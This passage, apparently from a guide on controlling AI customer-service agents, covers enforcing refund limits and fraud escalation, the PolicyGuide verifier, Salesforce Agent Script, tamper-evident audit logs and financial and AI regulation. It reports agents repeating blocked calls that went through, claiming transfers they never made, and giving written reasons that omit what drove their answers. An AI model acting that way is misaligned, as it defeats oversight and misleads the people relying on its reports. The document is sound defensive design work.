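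σ[..*i*] followed by τ breaks the rule for every possible continuation τ.

The refund limit fits this definition because once the agent has paid out $115, nothing later in the conversation can change the fact that it exceeded the limit. The rule "every fraud report eventually reaches a person" doesn't fit, because the agent could still transfer the customer at the next step, however long it has been discussing PINs. A monitor can therefore never establish that the agent has broken the rule for good.

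Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, the bank could satisfy its three prohibitions by switching the agent off.

### Making a duty enforceable

The bank can turn part of a duty into a prohibition by blocking later actions until the agent has completed the required step. For example, "identify the customer" becomes "no account tool runs until the login service has confirmed the customer's identity". This works well when the customer wants one of the blocked actions.

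Locking tools works less well for fraud. Suppose the software flags a message as a fraud report and locks every tool except the transfer to a person. The agent can still chat about PINs until the customer gives up and leaves. The software also has to withhold the agent's replies, so that the agent can only transfer the customer or do nothing.

A deadline also helps, because it defines when the agent has failed in its duty, but deadlines in seconds are harder to enforce. Schneider discusses a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set time. Although this is a safety property, a monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can stop the program before it exceeds the limit. The bank can therefore enforce "transfer her before the agent's next reply" by withholding the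 reply, but it can't enforce "a member of staff answers within three minutes" this way. When the three minutes are up, a timer can only start something else, such as a call to a second team.

The most direct solution is for the software to perform the step itself. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can both stop a program and insert actions into its activity. At the bank, the software could call the transfer function as soon as it detects a fraud report, without waiting for the model to request the transfer. The bank would then depend on the software to recognise the report and on a person to answer.

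### PolicyGuide and procedures with many steps

Required steps are harder to enforce when they must happen in a certain order. In the τ²-Bench telecoms tests, an agent dealing with an overdue bill must confirm that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment and then check that the bill is marked as paid. Kang and colleagues sorted the requirements in all three companies' policies and found that 27 of the telecoms company's 50 requirements make one action wait for the outcome of another, compared with two of 43 for the airline and one of 28 for the retailer.

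An action check covers such procedures poorly. PolicyGuard, the team's earlier system, runs only when the agent requests a write call. A conversation about a faulty phone may not include one, because the customer changes the settings herself. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect check can keep an agent to a procedure only if it runs before every action where the agent could first depart from the procedure. A later check can't undo a step taken out of order, though it can still block the next write call.

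Their newer system, PolicyGuide, therefore runs at every customer message. Before the service opens, a language model converts the company's policy into a workflow graph. Each point in the graph is a step, such as a question, a lookup or a decision, and the links show what may follow. The telecoms graph has 127 steps. The researchers checked the graphs by hand but did not edit them. During a conversation, the system works like this:

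1. The customer sends a message. Before the agent answers, a second model, the verifier, receives the policy, the graph, the conversation and a saved record of how far each request has got.
2. The verifier updates the list of open requests, adding new ones and dropping any that the customer has abandoned.
3. For each request, it moves through the graph from the saved position and stops at the first step that isn't complete. Facts count only if a tool result confirms them, while the customer's own messages are enough for her choices and consent.
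4. The software saves the new positions and gives the agent an instruction for the missing step.
5. If the agent requests a write call that its position doesn't allow, the software removes the call and runs the verifier again.

In one example, a customer asks for a flight from New York to Los Angeles and the agent goes straight to the booking tool. PolicyGuide sends the agent back to ask for her customer number. Over the following turns, it has the agent search for flights, work out baggage and insurance, and get her confirmation.

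With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, PolicyGuide raised pass^4 on the telecoms tasks from 19.3% to 61.4%, and single-attempt success from 38.4% to 86.6%. PolicyGuard had barely helped on the same tasks. On retail tasks, where almost nothing has to happen in a set order, pass^4 was 61.4% with PolicyGuide and 59.6% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

### The same graph in the agent's prompt

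Kang and colleagues tested whether giving the agent the graph to read would bring the same benefit. They also tested a verifier that had the policy's ordinary text but no graph. The retail and telecoms figures come from smaller sets of 40 tasks each, so they differ a little from those above.

| Set-up | Airline, pass^4 | Retail, pass^4 | Telecoms, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
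| Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the policy's text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Verifier with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Putting the graph in the prompt made the agent worse on retail tasks, where it completed 14 of the 40 in all four attempts, down from 23. Kang and colleagues don't explain the fall. The length of the prompt may be part of the reason, since the retail graph adds 104 steps to a policy that is mostly a list of simple conditions. The comparison also removes the verifier, the saved positions, the reminders and the blocking of write calls all at once, so it can't show which of them the agent needed most.

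The prompt did improve something that these scores miss. Two of the researchers drew up lists of the steps each telecoms task requires, in order, and the team compared 160 conversations per system with them:

| Set-up | Right outcome | Right outcome and right procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

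The agent succeeded no more often with the graph in its prompt, but it followed the whole procedure in more than twice as many conversations. PolicyGuide did even better, though 52 of its 142 successes had a required step missing or out of order.

### Advice from a model

PolicyGuide, as tested, was advisory rather than an enforced constraint. After the software removes a forbidden write call, it lets further ones through until the customer sends another message. When researchers forced the agent to repeat blocked calls, all 182 repeats went through. The exception was unauthorised transfers to a person, where the software blocked all 39 repeats. At our bank, this could keep a fraud victim from reaching staff if the verifier had misread her message.

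The verifier is also a language model, so it can misjudge whether a step is complete, and it fails open. Kang and colleagues advise against using PolicyGuide as the only control on high-stakes actions. With PolicyGuide, the average telecoms conversation took about four minutes instead of 45 seconds and cost an extra $0.56 in model fees.

A bank could still use such a guide for long procedures and add ordinary action checks for the few steps that matter most. The guide would help the agent find the right step, and the checks would apply even if the agent ignored the guide.

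### Products in which code chooses the next step

Several companies sell tools in which code chooses the next step and the model chooses the wording. One aim is to guarantee the order of steps. *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026), a post for Salesforce developers, gives the example of verifying a customer before sharing her order details.

Agent Script, Salesforce's language for building agents, mixes two kinds of line. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, logic instructions run the same way every time, and the model interprets prompt instructions. A guide for software architects from Salesforce applies this to a bank transfer:

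1. The script checks that it has a source account, a destination account and an amount above zero. If one is missing, the model asks for it.
2. Code compares the amount with the transfer limit.
3. Code fetches the balance and checks that it covers the amount.
4. Only after all these checks pass does the software add the transfer tool to the list the model can see. Code fills in the accounts and the amount.

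The tool starts hidden and stays hidden if the check never runs. This is the lock described earlier, and the model can still explain a refusal or answer a side question in its own words.

The guide also describes ways to get this wrong. Salesforce tells architects never to let the model set the variable that reveals the tool, because the order of steps would then depend on the model again. If an action's result is set to go directly to the customer, the platform leaves the loop early and skips any code scheduled to run after the model's reply. A required step placed there, such as opening a fraud case, would sometimes not happen. Code scheduled before the model's turn runs reliably, but it runs again after every tool call, so it might open three cases for one stolen card unless it first checks whether a case exists.

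For the bank's fraud rule, part of a script could look like this:

```
instructions: ->
    if @variables.fraud_reported == True:
        transition to @subagent.fraud_handover
```

A subagent is a part of the agent with its own instructions and tools. Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* explains that the software works through the instructions from top to bottom before the model starts reasoning, and that a transition takes effect immediately. The model therefore can't give advice about PINs first. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agent Script* describes a looser alternative, in which the developer gives the model the transition as a tool and the model decides whether to use it.

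Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* lists escalation to a human representative as a tool, which is a function the model can choose to call. Code can move the customer into the fraud subagent and leave the model with no other tool, but the model can still write a reply instead of calling the escalation tool. If the bank wants to guarantee escalation, it has to confirm that code starts the transfer.

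Salesforce's documentation explains these mechanisms but includes no measurements of how often they help. The closest test is of FlowAgent, a research system that puts the procedure in the agent's prompt and uses code to control the order of tool calls. Kang and colleagues ran it on the 40 telecoms tasks with the same workflow as PolicyGuide. Its pass^4 was 35.0%, compared with 25.0% for the prompt alone and 67.5% for PolicyGuide. The gain over the prompt alone is modest, but FlowAgent leaves more to the model than a fully scripted workflow would.

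Scripts can also be too rigid. Suppose a bank customer is halfway through a transfer when she writes, "Wait, there's a payment here I never made." If the script's next step is to collect the destination account, the agent may just ask her for it. The bank should check every message for possible fraud before the agent continues with the script.

### What should trigger an escalation

The software can start a transfer only if it can detect the reason for one, and some reasons are much easier to detect than others:

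| Trigger | How software can detect it | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a person | A button, or the words of her message | Yes for the button; a model has to interpret most messages |
| Amount over a limit | Comparison with the limit | Yes |
| Failed identification | Count of failed attempts in the login service | Yes |
| Reported fraud | A "report fraud" button, or the words of her message | Yes for the button; a model has to interpret most messages |
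| Signs of vulnerability or self-harm | The words of her message, or a note that staff have already put on her record | Yes for the note only |

Even a deterministic trigger can fail to fire. Suppose the bank sends every refund request above $100 to a supervisor. The trigger checks the amount in each tool call, but an agent that has been given the limit may decline the request without calling the tool, so the supervisor never sees it. The prompt has to include an instruction to submit such requests.

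Failed identification is simpler, because the login service can lock the account tools and start the transfer after three wrong codes. The member of staff must be able to see that the customer has not proved who she is. Otherwise, someone who failed the software's check could try again with a person who assumes she passed it.

Signs of vulnerability are often indirect. "I can't see a way out of this" might refer to a mortgage contract or to suicide, and matching keywords won't show which. Since missing a reference to suicide could be fatal, the bank should set its classifier to flag doubtful messages. The software can then immediately send an approved message with a crisis line's number while the customer waits for a person.

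Some products leave all these triggers to the model. Twilio, which sells communications software, suggests listing common reasons for escalation in the system prompt and giving the model a handoff tool. Escalation then depends on a prompted instruction, even for triggers that code could test exactly. The instruction is still a useful addition to separate triggers, because the model has the whole conversation and may detect a problem they miss.

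### Combining a keyword rule with a classifier

Suppose 10,000 of the bank's million conversations each year include a report of fraud in the customer's own words. A keyword rule that looks for "fraud", "stolen" and similar words catches 60% of them, and a classifier catches 90%. The software starts a transfer if either one fires. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04,

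so together they catch 96%, and 400 reports a year get past both.

The misses probably aren't independent. "My card was stolen" is easy for both, while "what's this £40 to a shop in Leeds?" contains no keyword and may look to a classifier like an ordinary question about a payment. In general, the share that both miss is

(share the keywords miss) × (share of *those* that the classifier misses).

If the classifier misses 20% of the reports without keywords, the two together miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8% of all reports. They then catch 92%, and missed reports double to 800. In the worst case, the keywords catch nothing that the classifier misses, and the combined catch rate stays at 90%. The bank can find out which case applies by running both on old conversations that staff later recorded as fraud.

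False alarms add up as well. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000 conversations, again independently, the two together flag

(1 − 0.99²) × 990,000 ≈ 19,700.

With the 9,600 real reports, that makes about 29,300 transfers a year, and two-thirds of them are unnecessary.

A "report fraud" button at the top of the chat would reduce reliance on both detectors, because software doesn't have to infer what a customer means when she presses it.

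### Transferring a conversation and approving an action

Products use "escalation" to mean either a transfer, in which a person takes over the conversation, or an approval, in which the agent continues the conversation but needs a person's decision before taking one action. *Escalations*, part of the automation company UiPath's guide to building agents, covers cases such as having a person validate details before a tool runs or approve an exception. A stolen card calls for a transfer, while a $140 refund that the bank might allow as an exception needs only an approval.

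Prohibitions and duties also fail differently when no one is available. Software can fully enforce a prohibition such as "No refund above $100 without a supervisor's approval" by holding the refund until a supervisor approves it, though the delay annoys the customer. It can't do the same for a duty such as "A person takes over every fraud report", because someone has to be there to take over, and until then the thief can keep spending.

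An approval should cover one exact action, as customer confirmations do in LEANGUARD, so a supervisor's approval of a $140 refund wouldn't let the agent refund $190.

### Approvers who approve everything

A supervisor who receives 200 refund requests in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each. If only two of them should be denied, she could approve all 200 without reading them and still be right 99% of the time, so nobody could tell from her record whether she was careful.

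The bank can test how well the reviewer catches bad refunds by adding requests that clearly break its policy and would pay nothing if approved. If she rejects only five of 20, the approval step is probably stopping about a quarter of the bad refunds, though 20 tests give only a rough estimate.

Sending the supervisor fewer requests would help more than telling her to concentrate. Code can reject requests that no supervisor may approve and pay those clearly within the limit, so that she sees only those that need judgement. Her screen should also show the ledger. If it shows only the agent's summary, and the summary leaves out the $80 refunded earlier in the month, she will approve the agent's mistake.

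### Staff to answer the transfers

The 29,300 fraud transfers in the example average about 80 a day. At ten minutes each, they take more than 13 hours of staff time daily, mostly for false alarms. Transfers also arrive unevenly. If a large shop loses its customers' card details, the bank might get a week's worth of fraud reports in an afternoon.

Zendesk, which makes customer service software, gives the example of a team of four working from nine to five and handling 200 to 250 conversations a day. It warns that too many escalations would overload the team and leave customers waiting. It advises such a team to keep live transfers for high-impact issues and to offer them only when the AI agent can't guide the customer to a self-service page.

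A bank with too few staff has a reason to make its escalation triggers less sensitive, because fewer transfers keep queues short. But this can leave customers stuck with a machine, and it harms those whose fraud reports the triggers then miss. It would be safer to choose the triggers first, test how many transfers they cause, and hire enough staff to handle that number. If the bank can't, it should put fraud reports ahead of other transfers in the queue.

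### What the person receives

If an agent transfers a customer without passing on any information, the customer has to start again. Twilio's handoff tool takes a written reason from the model, and a developer can add details that help route the conversation to the right team.

When a customer reports a stolen card, the staff member needs to know who the customer is, whether the login service has confirmed their identity, which payments they dispute and whether the card is already blocked. The software should take as much of this as possible from its own records. A summary from the model is quicker to read than the conversation, but it can be wrong. If the customer disputes two payments and the summary mentions only one, staff may not investigate the other, so they should be able to open the full conversation with one click.

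### Transfers that nobody answers

An agent may announce a transfer without making one. In the 40-task telecoms test, 18 of PolicyGuide's 160 conversations failed. In eight of them, according to Kang and colleagues, the agent said that a transfer was needed but didn't call the transfer tool. In the other ten, the verifier sent the customer to a person although the policy offered a way to fix the problem. To prevent the first kind of failure, the bank can have the software both start the transfer and write the message that announces it.

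A transfer that starts can still fail. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* says the escalation tool needs an active connection to the company's routing system and a defined route. A bank could break the fraud transfer by changing its routing, even if it doesn't change the agent, so the bank should test the transfer regularly from a real chat window.

Often nobody is available. Salesforce's *Transfer the Bot Session to Another Target* describes an older chatbot interface in which the company's software must report a failed transfer to the bot and give the reason, which can be "NoAgentAvailable". The bot then moves to a prepared dialogue, which can send the customer somewhere else. Zendesk's chat widget has separate events for a customer who is waiting in a queue and one who has reached a person. The bank should count its duty as done only at the second event. If its reports count every transfer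 that starts, they will show that every fraud report reached someone, even on a night with no staff on duty.

At three in the morning, the bank's software might go through these steps:

1. It detects the fraud report and offers to block the card, which needs no member of staff.
2. It requests a transfer and starts a timer.
3. If nobody joins within three minutes, it gives the customer the number of the 24-hour fraud line and opens a case for the morning.
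4. If nobody has picked up the case by 9 a.m., it alerts a manager.

Software can enforce every one of these steps, but none of them can make the manager act.

### Laws on access to a person

In Spain, access to a person is becoming a legal duty for many companies. BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), the customer service law as published in the country's official gazette, has been in force since December 28, 2025. Companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt their services, as KPMG (2026) confirms in a legal briefing. (The law's preamble mentions six months, but its binding text gives twelve.)

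It applies to two groups of companies, wherever they are based:

- Companies of any size that provide certain basic services in Spain: water, gas and electricity, passenger transport, post, electronic communications and financial services.
- Other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain, if they or their group had at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million on the balance sheet in the previous year. Meeting one of these conditions is enough.

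Article 8 prohibits companies from using answering machines or similar systems as the only form of customer service. A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any point in the conversation, through an option in its main menu. The person must answer in real time and give some identification at the start. Companies must answer 95% of these requests, "on average", in under three minutes. A customer who is unhappy with the answer can ask for a supervisor, and the company may not cut her off because the wait is long.

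The menu option is easy to enforce because a button needs no classifier. Schneider showed that a monitor can't enforce a deadline like the three-minute target by stopping a program, so companies will have to meet it with staff. The law also ties customer service hours to business hours, which for an online business means the hours when customers can make purchases. A web shop that sells all night therefore appears to need people all night. Any company covered by Article 8 would break it by following Zendesk's advice to offer a person only as a last resort.

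Under BOE's text, the financial sector's own rules on customer service come first, and this law only fills gaps in them. The same is true for telecoms companies. Several of the law's articles don't apply to the financial sector at all, but Article 8 isn't excluded. A Spanish version of our bank would have to check whether banking rules already cover access to a person before relying on either text.

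California's SB 243, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, which includes referring a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. The law doesn't require a member of staff to join the conversation.

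SB 243 excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover our bank's agent. If a customer in California tells that agent she wants to die, this law doesn't require the bank to give her a hotline number, so the bank has to make that rule itself.

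## Audit logs in regulated firms

The bank may later have to show that its agent followed the rules the bank set. Suppose a customer asks in early December for a refund of $140 in fees and doesn't get it. In March, she complains that the agent treated her unfairly. To answer her, the bank needs to know what the agent requested, what the refund limit was on the day she asked, and how much the bank had already refunded her that month.

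### Transcripts, traces and decision records

The bank can keep three kinds of record of her conversation:

- A transcript contains what the customer and the agent wrote. In hers, the agent writes that it can refund at most $100 a month.
- A technical trace lists the steps the software took, such as each request to the model and each tool call, with times. Hers includes a refund call for $140 and an error from the gateway 12 milliseconds later. Engineers use traces mainly to find faults.
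- A decision record states which rule the software applied to which request, on what facts and with what verdict.

The transcript isn't enough to settle the customer's complaint, because the agent may have quoted her the wrong limit. The trace shows that something blocked the refund, but may omit the rule and the ledger total. A vendor that advertises an "audit log" could mean any of the three kinds of record, so the bank should ask which.

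### The record of the $140 refund

The decision record for her refund could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 | Log service |
| Time | December 3, 2026, 14:07:22 UTC | Gateway |
| Customer | 1042 | Login |
| Agent and model version | Support agent 5.2, with the model's exact version | Bank's settings |
| Request | Refund fee, $140 | Model's tool call |
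| Rule version | Refund limit 7: at most $100 per calendar month | Rule store |
| Facts read | $0 refunded so far in December | Ledger |
| Verdict | Reject (0 + 140 > 100), enforcement on | Check |
| Message returned | "Monthly limit $100, of which $100 is left" | Check |

Only the request comes from the model. Everything else comes from systems that neither the model nor the customer can change.

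Keeping the check's message in the log helps the bank find out which part of the system went wrong. If the check returned "$100 is left" and the agent then told the customer that she could have nothing, the check worked and the agent misled her, so the bank owes her an apology and probably the $100.

The entry "enforcement on" shows that the policy engine wasn't in trial mode. Without this entry, an auditor might count a refund as blocked when the bank had paid it.

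The bank's other rules require different records. For account access, the record should list which accounts the database returned, because reading an account does not change it. For fraud reports, it should show when the software detected the report, when it requested a transfer and when a person joined. For investment advice, it should include the reply, the classifier's version and score, and the threshold. Somebody would still have to read the reply to decide whether it was advice.

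### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Now suppose the bank puts the same limit in its system prompt but has no program to check requests against it. The agent correctly declines the $140. The bank can store the prompt, the transcript and the trace, but none of them contains a decision record, because no program compared the request with the limit. The agent may have applied the rule, decided that the fees were fair, or misread a different rule.

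If the agent pays the $140 instead, that is a silent violation, which the bank can find only by checking its ledger. A bank that relies on prompts should do this every night. But the check finds violations only after the money has gone, and only if they leave a trace in some other system.

The bank could instruct the agent to write down its reasons before each decision. An entry such as "declined, because the total would exceed $100" would resemble a decision record, but the model would have written it, and the reasons a model gives are not always the ones that affected its output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but the bank couldn't tell from a single explanation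 whether it was accurate.

A correct decision doesn't prove that the rule caused it either. When Yao and colleagues deleted the retail policy from GPT-4o's prompt, the agent still completed nearly as many tasks as before. The bank could run a similar test by changing the limit in the prompt to $200 and replaying the conversation many times. If the agent still declines the $140, the limit probably wasn't its reason. The test would provide evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but it wouldn't establish why it declined the $140 on December 3.

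With an enforced check, the bank still doesn't know why the model requested $140, but it can explain the rejection because the rule and the recorded facts fully determine the verdict.

### Making the log trustworthy

A decision record is useful as evidence only if nobody could have changed it to suit the bank. The gateway should write the record, and the agent should have no credentials for the log and no tool that can edit it. The log should also store each item in its own field. If the software appended messages to a text file, the customer could type a line that looked like a log entry approving her refund.

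The log should be append-only, meaning the software can add records but can't change or remove them until their retention period ends. To correct a mistake, the bank adds a new record that refers to the old one.

An administrator may still be able to get around this, so the log can also chain its records together with hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same code. Let *r*ᵢ be record number *i*, *H* the hash function and *h*ᵢ the code stored with the record. Then

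*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Each code therefore depends on every record before it. If somebody changes the $140 in record 48,213 to $40, its code no longer matches. Correcting that code makes the next one wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

The chain isn't much protection by itself, because someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the codes in a few seconds. She could also delete the last 50 records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. If the bank sends the latest code and record number to an outside party, such as its auditor, once an hour, any later change or deletion in the records up to that point will produce a mismatch. Newer records remain unprotected until the next copy is sent.

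### Finding missing records

A log that no one has altered can still be incomplete. If the bank logs only rejections, it can't show that it applied the limit to the refunds it paid, so the check should record every decision and every fault.

It is safer to log the verdict before paying a refund, and to hold the call until the log service confirms that it has stored the record. If the software pays first, a crash before it writes the record leaves a payment with no record. After the call, the software adds a second record with the result. If the log service is down, no refunds go out, which is inconvenient but consistent with having the check fail closed.

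The bank can test for gaps by comparing the log with the ledger. Let *P* be the set of agent refunds in the ledger and *A* the set of "allow" records. Then

- refunds in *P* but not in *A* went out without a recorded check, and
- records in *A* but not in *P* are approvals that led to no payment, perhaps because the refund tool failed.

Suppose a bank's ledger has 12,407 refunds for December and 12,398 of them match an "allow" record. The bank should investigate the other nine. Their records could have been lost, or an engineer may have left a direct connection to the refund service.

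This comparison doesn't find rejections missing from the log, because a rejected refund leaves no entry in the ledger. To find those, the bank can compare the number of calls the gateway received with the number of verdicts in the log.

### Replaying a decision

With a complete record, an auditor can rerun a check and see whether it gives the same result, but she has to use the version of the rule that was in force at the time. If a check rejected a $140 request in December and the bank raised its limit to $150 in January, the current rule would allow the request, and the rejection would look like a mistake. The bank has to keep every old version of the rule and the code that ran it.

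She also has to use the facts from the record, because the ledger in March may show a refund that the bank posted to December after the check ran.

Replay is less reliable when a check uses a model as the judge, because the model's verdict can vary even with the same input. After a few years, the provider may also have withdrawn that version of the model, in which case the auditor has to rely on the stored score and her own reading of the text.

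### What a perfect log would still miss

The decision log records only what passed through the check. Comparing it with the ledger can expose payments that bypassed the check, but only if the comparison includes every way the agent can pay a customer, including goodwill credits. If the agent read an account through an unchecked route, the bank would need the database's own access log to find out.

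An auditor who replays a decision from the log can't detect errors in the recorded facts. If the ledger posts refunds overnight, the record for an afternoon refund may contain "$0 refunded so far" when the customer received $80 that morning. The auditor would run the rule on $0 and get the same wrong verdict.

If the agent wrongly tells a customer that she has no refund left and never requests one, the transcript is the only record of the mistake. The bank therefore needs to keep some transcripts even if its decision log is excellent.

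### What US brokerage rules require

Brokerage firms have some of the oldest and most detailed record-keeping duties. In the US, these duties come mainly from Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 and the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokerage firms. These rules don't apply to the bank's ordinary accounts, but they would apply to a brokerage subsidiary that used the same agent.

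Rule 17a-4 requires a firm to keep the communications it receives and sends about its business for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. The firm must keep certain other records, such as ledgers, for six years. A chat about a customer's brokerage account appears to be such a communication, so the rule would cover the transcript. The rule doesn't mention decision records, so a firm would have to work out whether they fall into any category it lists.

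The rule requires firms to store electronic records either in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a complete, time-stamped audit trail that includes every change and deletion and lets the firm recreate the original. The SEC added the audit-trail option in 2022. Neither option requires a hash chain, though one could help to show that an audit trail is complete.

FINRA Rule 4511 requires firms to keep their FINRA records in a format that complies with Rule 17a-4, and to keep them for at least six years if no other retention period applies. Rule 3110 requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules.

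### FINRA's suggestions for agents

FINRA also publishes an annual report on what it has seen at firms. In the 2026 edition, FINRA (2025) says its rules are meant to be technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The rules on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing can all apply when a firm uses generative AI.

The edition lists practices that firms "may want to consider", including storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people review the outputs. For agents, FINRA suggests that firms think about how to monitor what an agent can access, track its actions and decisions, and set guardrails that restrict it. It warns that complicated multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain.

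The report "does not create any new legal or regulatory requirements", and it tells readers not to infer that firms must adopt its suggestions. A firm that kept no log of its agent's actions would therefore not break a rule simply by ignoring the report, but it might still break Rule 3110 if it couldn't supervise the agent without a log.

The 2027 edition of FINRA's oversight report appeared on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25% of FINRA's member firms say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The oversight report warns that agents working with little or no human validation pose risks that "limited auditability" may make worse. It suggests detailed activity logs, restricted access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down.

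It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. Almazora describes these as suggested practices, like those of the year before. Our bank's agent would not meet this one, because it issues refunds. A brokerage firm could follow the suggestion by letting its agent prepare a refund and having an employee or a separate program issue it. The separate program would need to apply the limit itself, because a program that paid whatever the agent prepared would add little protection.

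### Health data

The US health privacy law HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. The "audit controls" standard in its security rule requires them to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. The standard doesn't list which events to record or what each entry must contain.

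A clinic's support agent would need a log of the patient records it opened, because "activity" includes viewing records as well as changing them. Among the three kinds of record, the closest match is the trace, or the database's access log. The standard also requires the clinic to "examine" activity, so storing every access without ever reviewing the log meets only half of it.

HIPAA requires firms to keep certain documents, such as their security policies, for six years. Its audit controls standard sets no retention period for raw logs, but a clinic should get legal advice before deleting any that are less than six years old.

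### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has logging duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Most customer service agents are not in this class. An agent that answers questions about fees and refunds up to $100 doesn't appear in the Act's list of high-risk uses, but an agent could enter the class if its company intends it to do any of these things:

- assess a person's creditworthiness or set their credit score
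- assess risk or set prices for an individual's life or health insurance
- decide whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits, on behalf of a public authority
- classify emergency calls
- infer a customer's emotions from biometric data, such as their voice

A call centre's AI agent that detects anger in a customer's voice may be high-risk under the Act's emotion recognition category. Detecting anger in typed words does not put an agent in that category, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data.

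The Act also exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task. An agent that collects payslips for a loan officer might qualify. It would lose the exemption if it profiled the applicant, which means using her personal data to evaluate, for example, her finances or reliability.

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to automatically record, throughout its lifetime, events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the company using the system. Other laws, in particular data protection law, can change these periods. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part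 of the records that financial law already requires.

Article 12 does not mention rule versions or verdicts for a system like a credit-scoring agent. A decision record would be a natural way to comply with the article, but a good trace might also be enough.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

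### The UK's Financial Conduct Authority

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority doesn't plan any rules specific to AI and expects firms to apply the existing ones. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that they are still subject to supervision without an AI rulebook, and advised them to be able to produce evidence of how their AI governance works in practice.

Two existing sets of rules matter most. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm to customers, give them the information they need and support their financial objectives. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of the business. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, both stay as they are after the review, an FCA-commissioned report on AI in retail finance. The law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

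On October 19, 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from its supervision, its contact with the industry and its programmes for testing AI. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, which LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) reprints, identifies three main areas:

- the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers
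- governance and accountability
- operational resilience, or how well a firm copes when its systems fail

The summary recommends that a firm compare each of its uses of AI with the examples and be ready to prove that it meets the FCA's expectations. It also predicts closer supervision. O'Hanlon (2026) reported for the insurance industry, in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, that the guidance warns of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers.

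Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they shed little light on what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports a warning from other lawyers, rather than an FCA announcement, that the regulator may act on failings it detected at more than 200 financial companies.

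The FCA followed this on November 24 with guidance specific to agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) highlights the regulator's reminder that a firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. Albu reports that this applies whether the firm builds a system or buys it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and which controls those risks require, in real time and under stress.

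If our bank were in the UK and bought its support agent from a vendor, it would have to understand the agent well enough to answer the FCA without relying on the vendor's marketing material. It would have to know that the agent can issue refunds without approval, what happens if the check fails, and how the service copes when thousands of customers report fraud in one afternoon. The decision log could provide much of the evidence. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing rules require firms to monitor how customers fare and to put things right where necessary, so the bank would need to review the log as well as keep it.

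The bank should agree with the vendor on access to the log before it signs the contract. If the vendor stores the decision records and deletes them when the contract ends, the bank may lose evidence it still needs. The bank should be able to export the records in a format it can read without the vendor's software.

The guidance also covers customers who use their own AI agents. According to Albu, firms should work out how to recognise these agents, what the customer has consented to and what the agents are allowed to do. The bank's decision record would need another field for this. If a customer's shopping assistant requests the $140 refund, the record should show that software made the request and that the customer had authorised it.

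By November 30, the insurance press had also covered the FCA's message to firms. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

### Evidence of control or enforcement outside the model

Rule 17a-4, Rule 4511 and Articles 12, 19 and 26 are mostly about records, and none of them explicitly requires an action check. A firm could comply with their logging provisions while its agent broke company policy every day, as long as the firm kept accurate records of the breaches.

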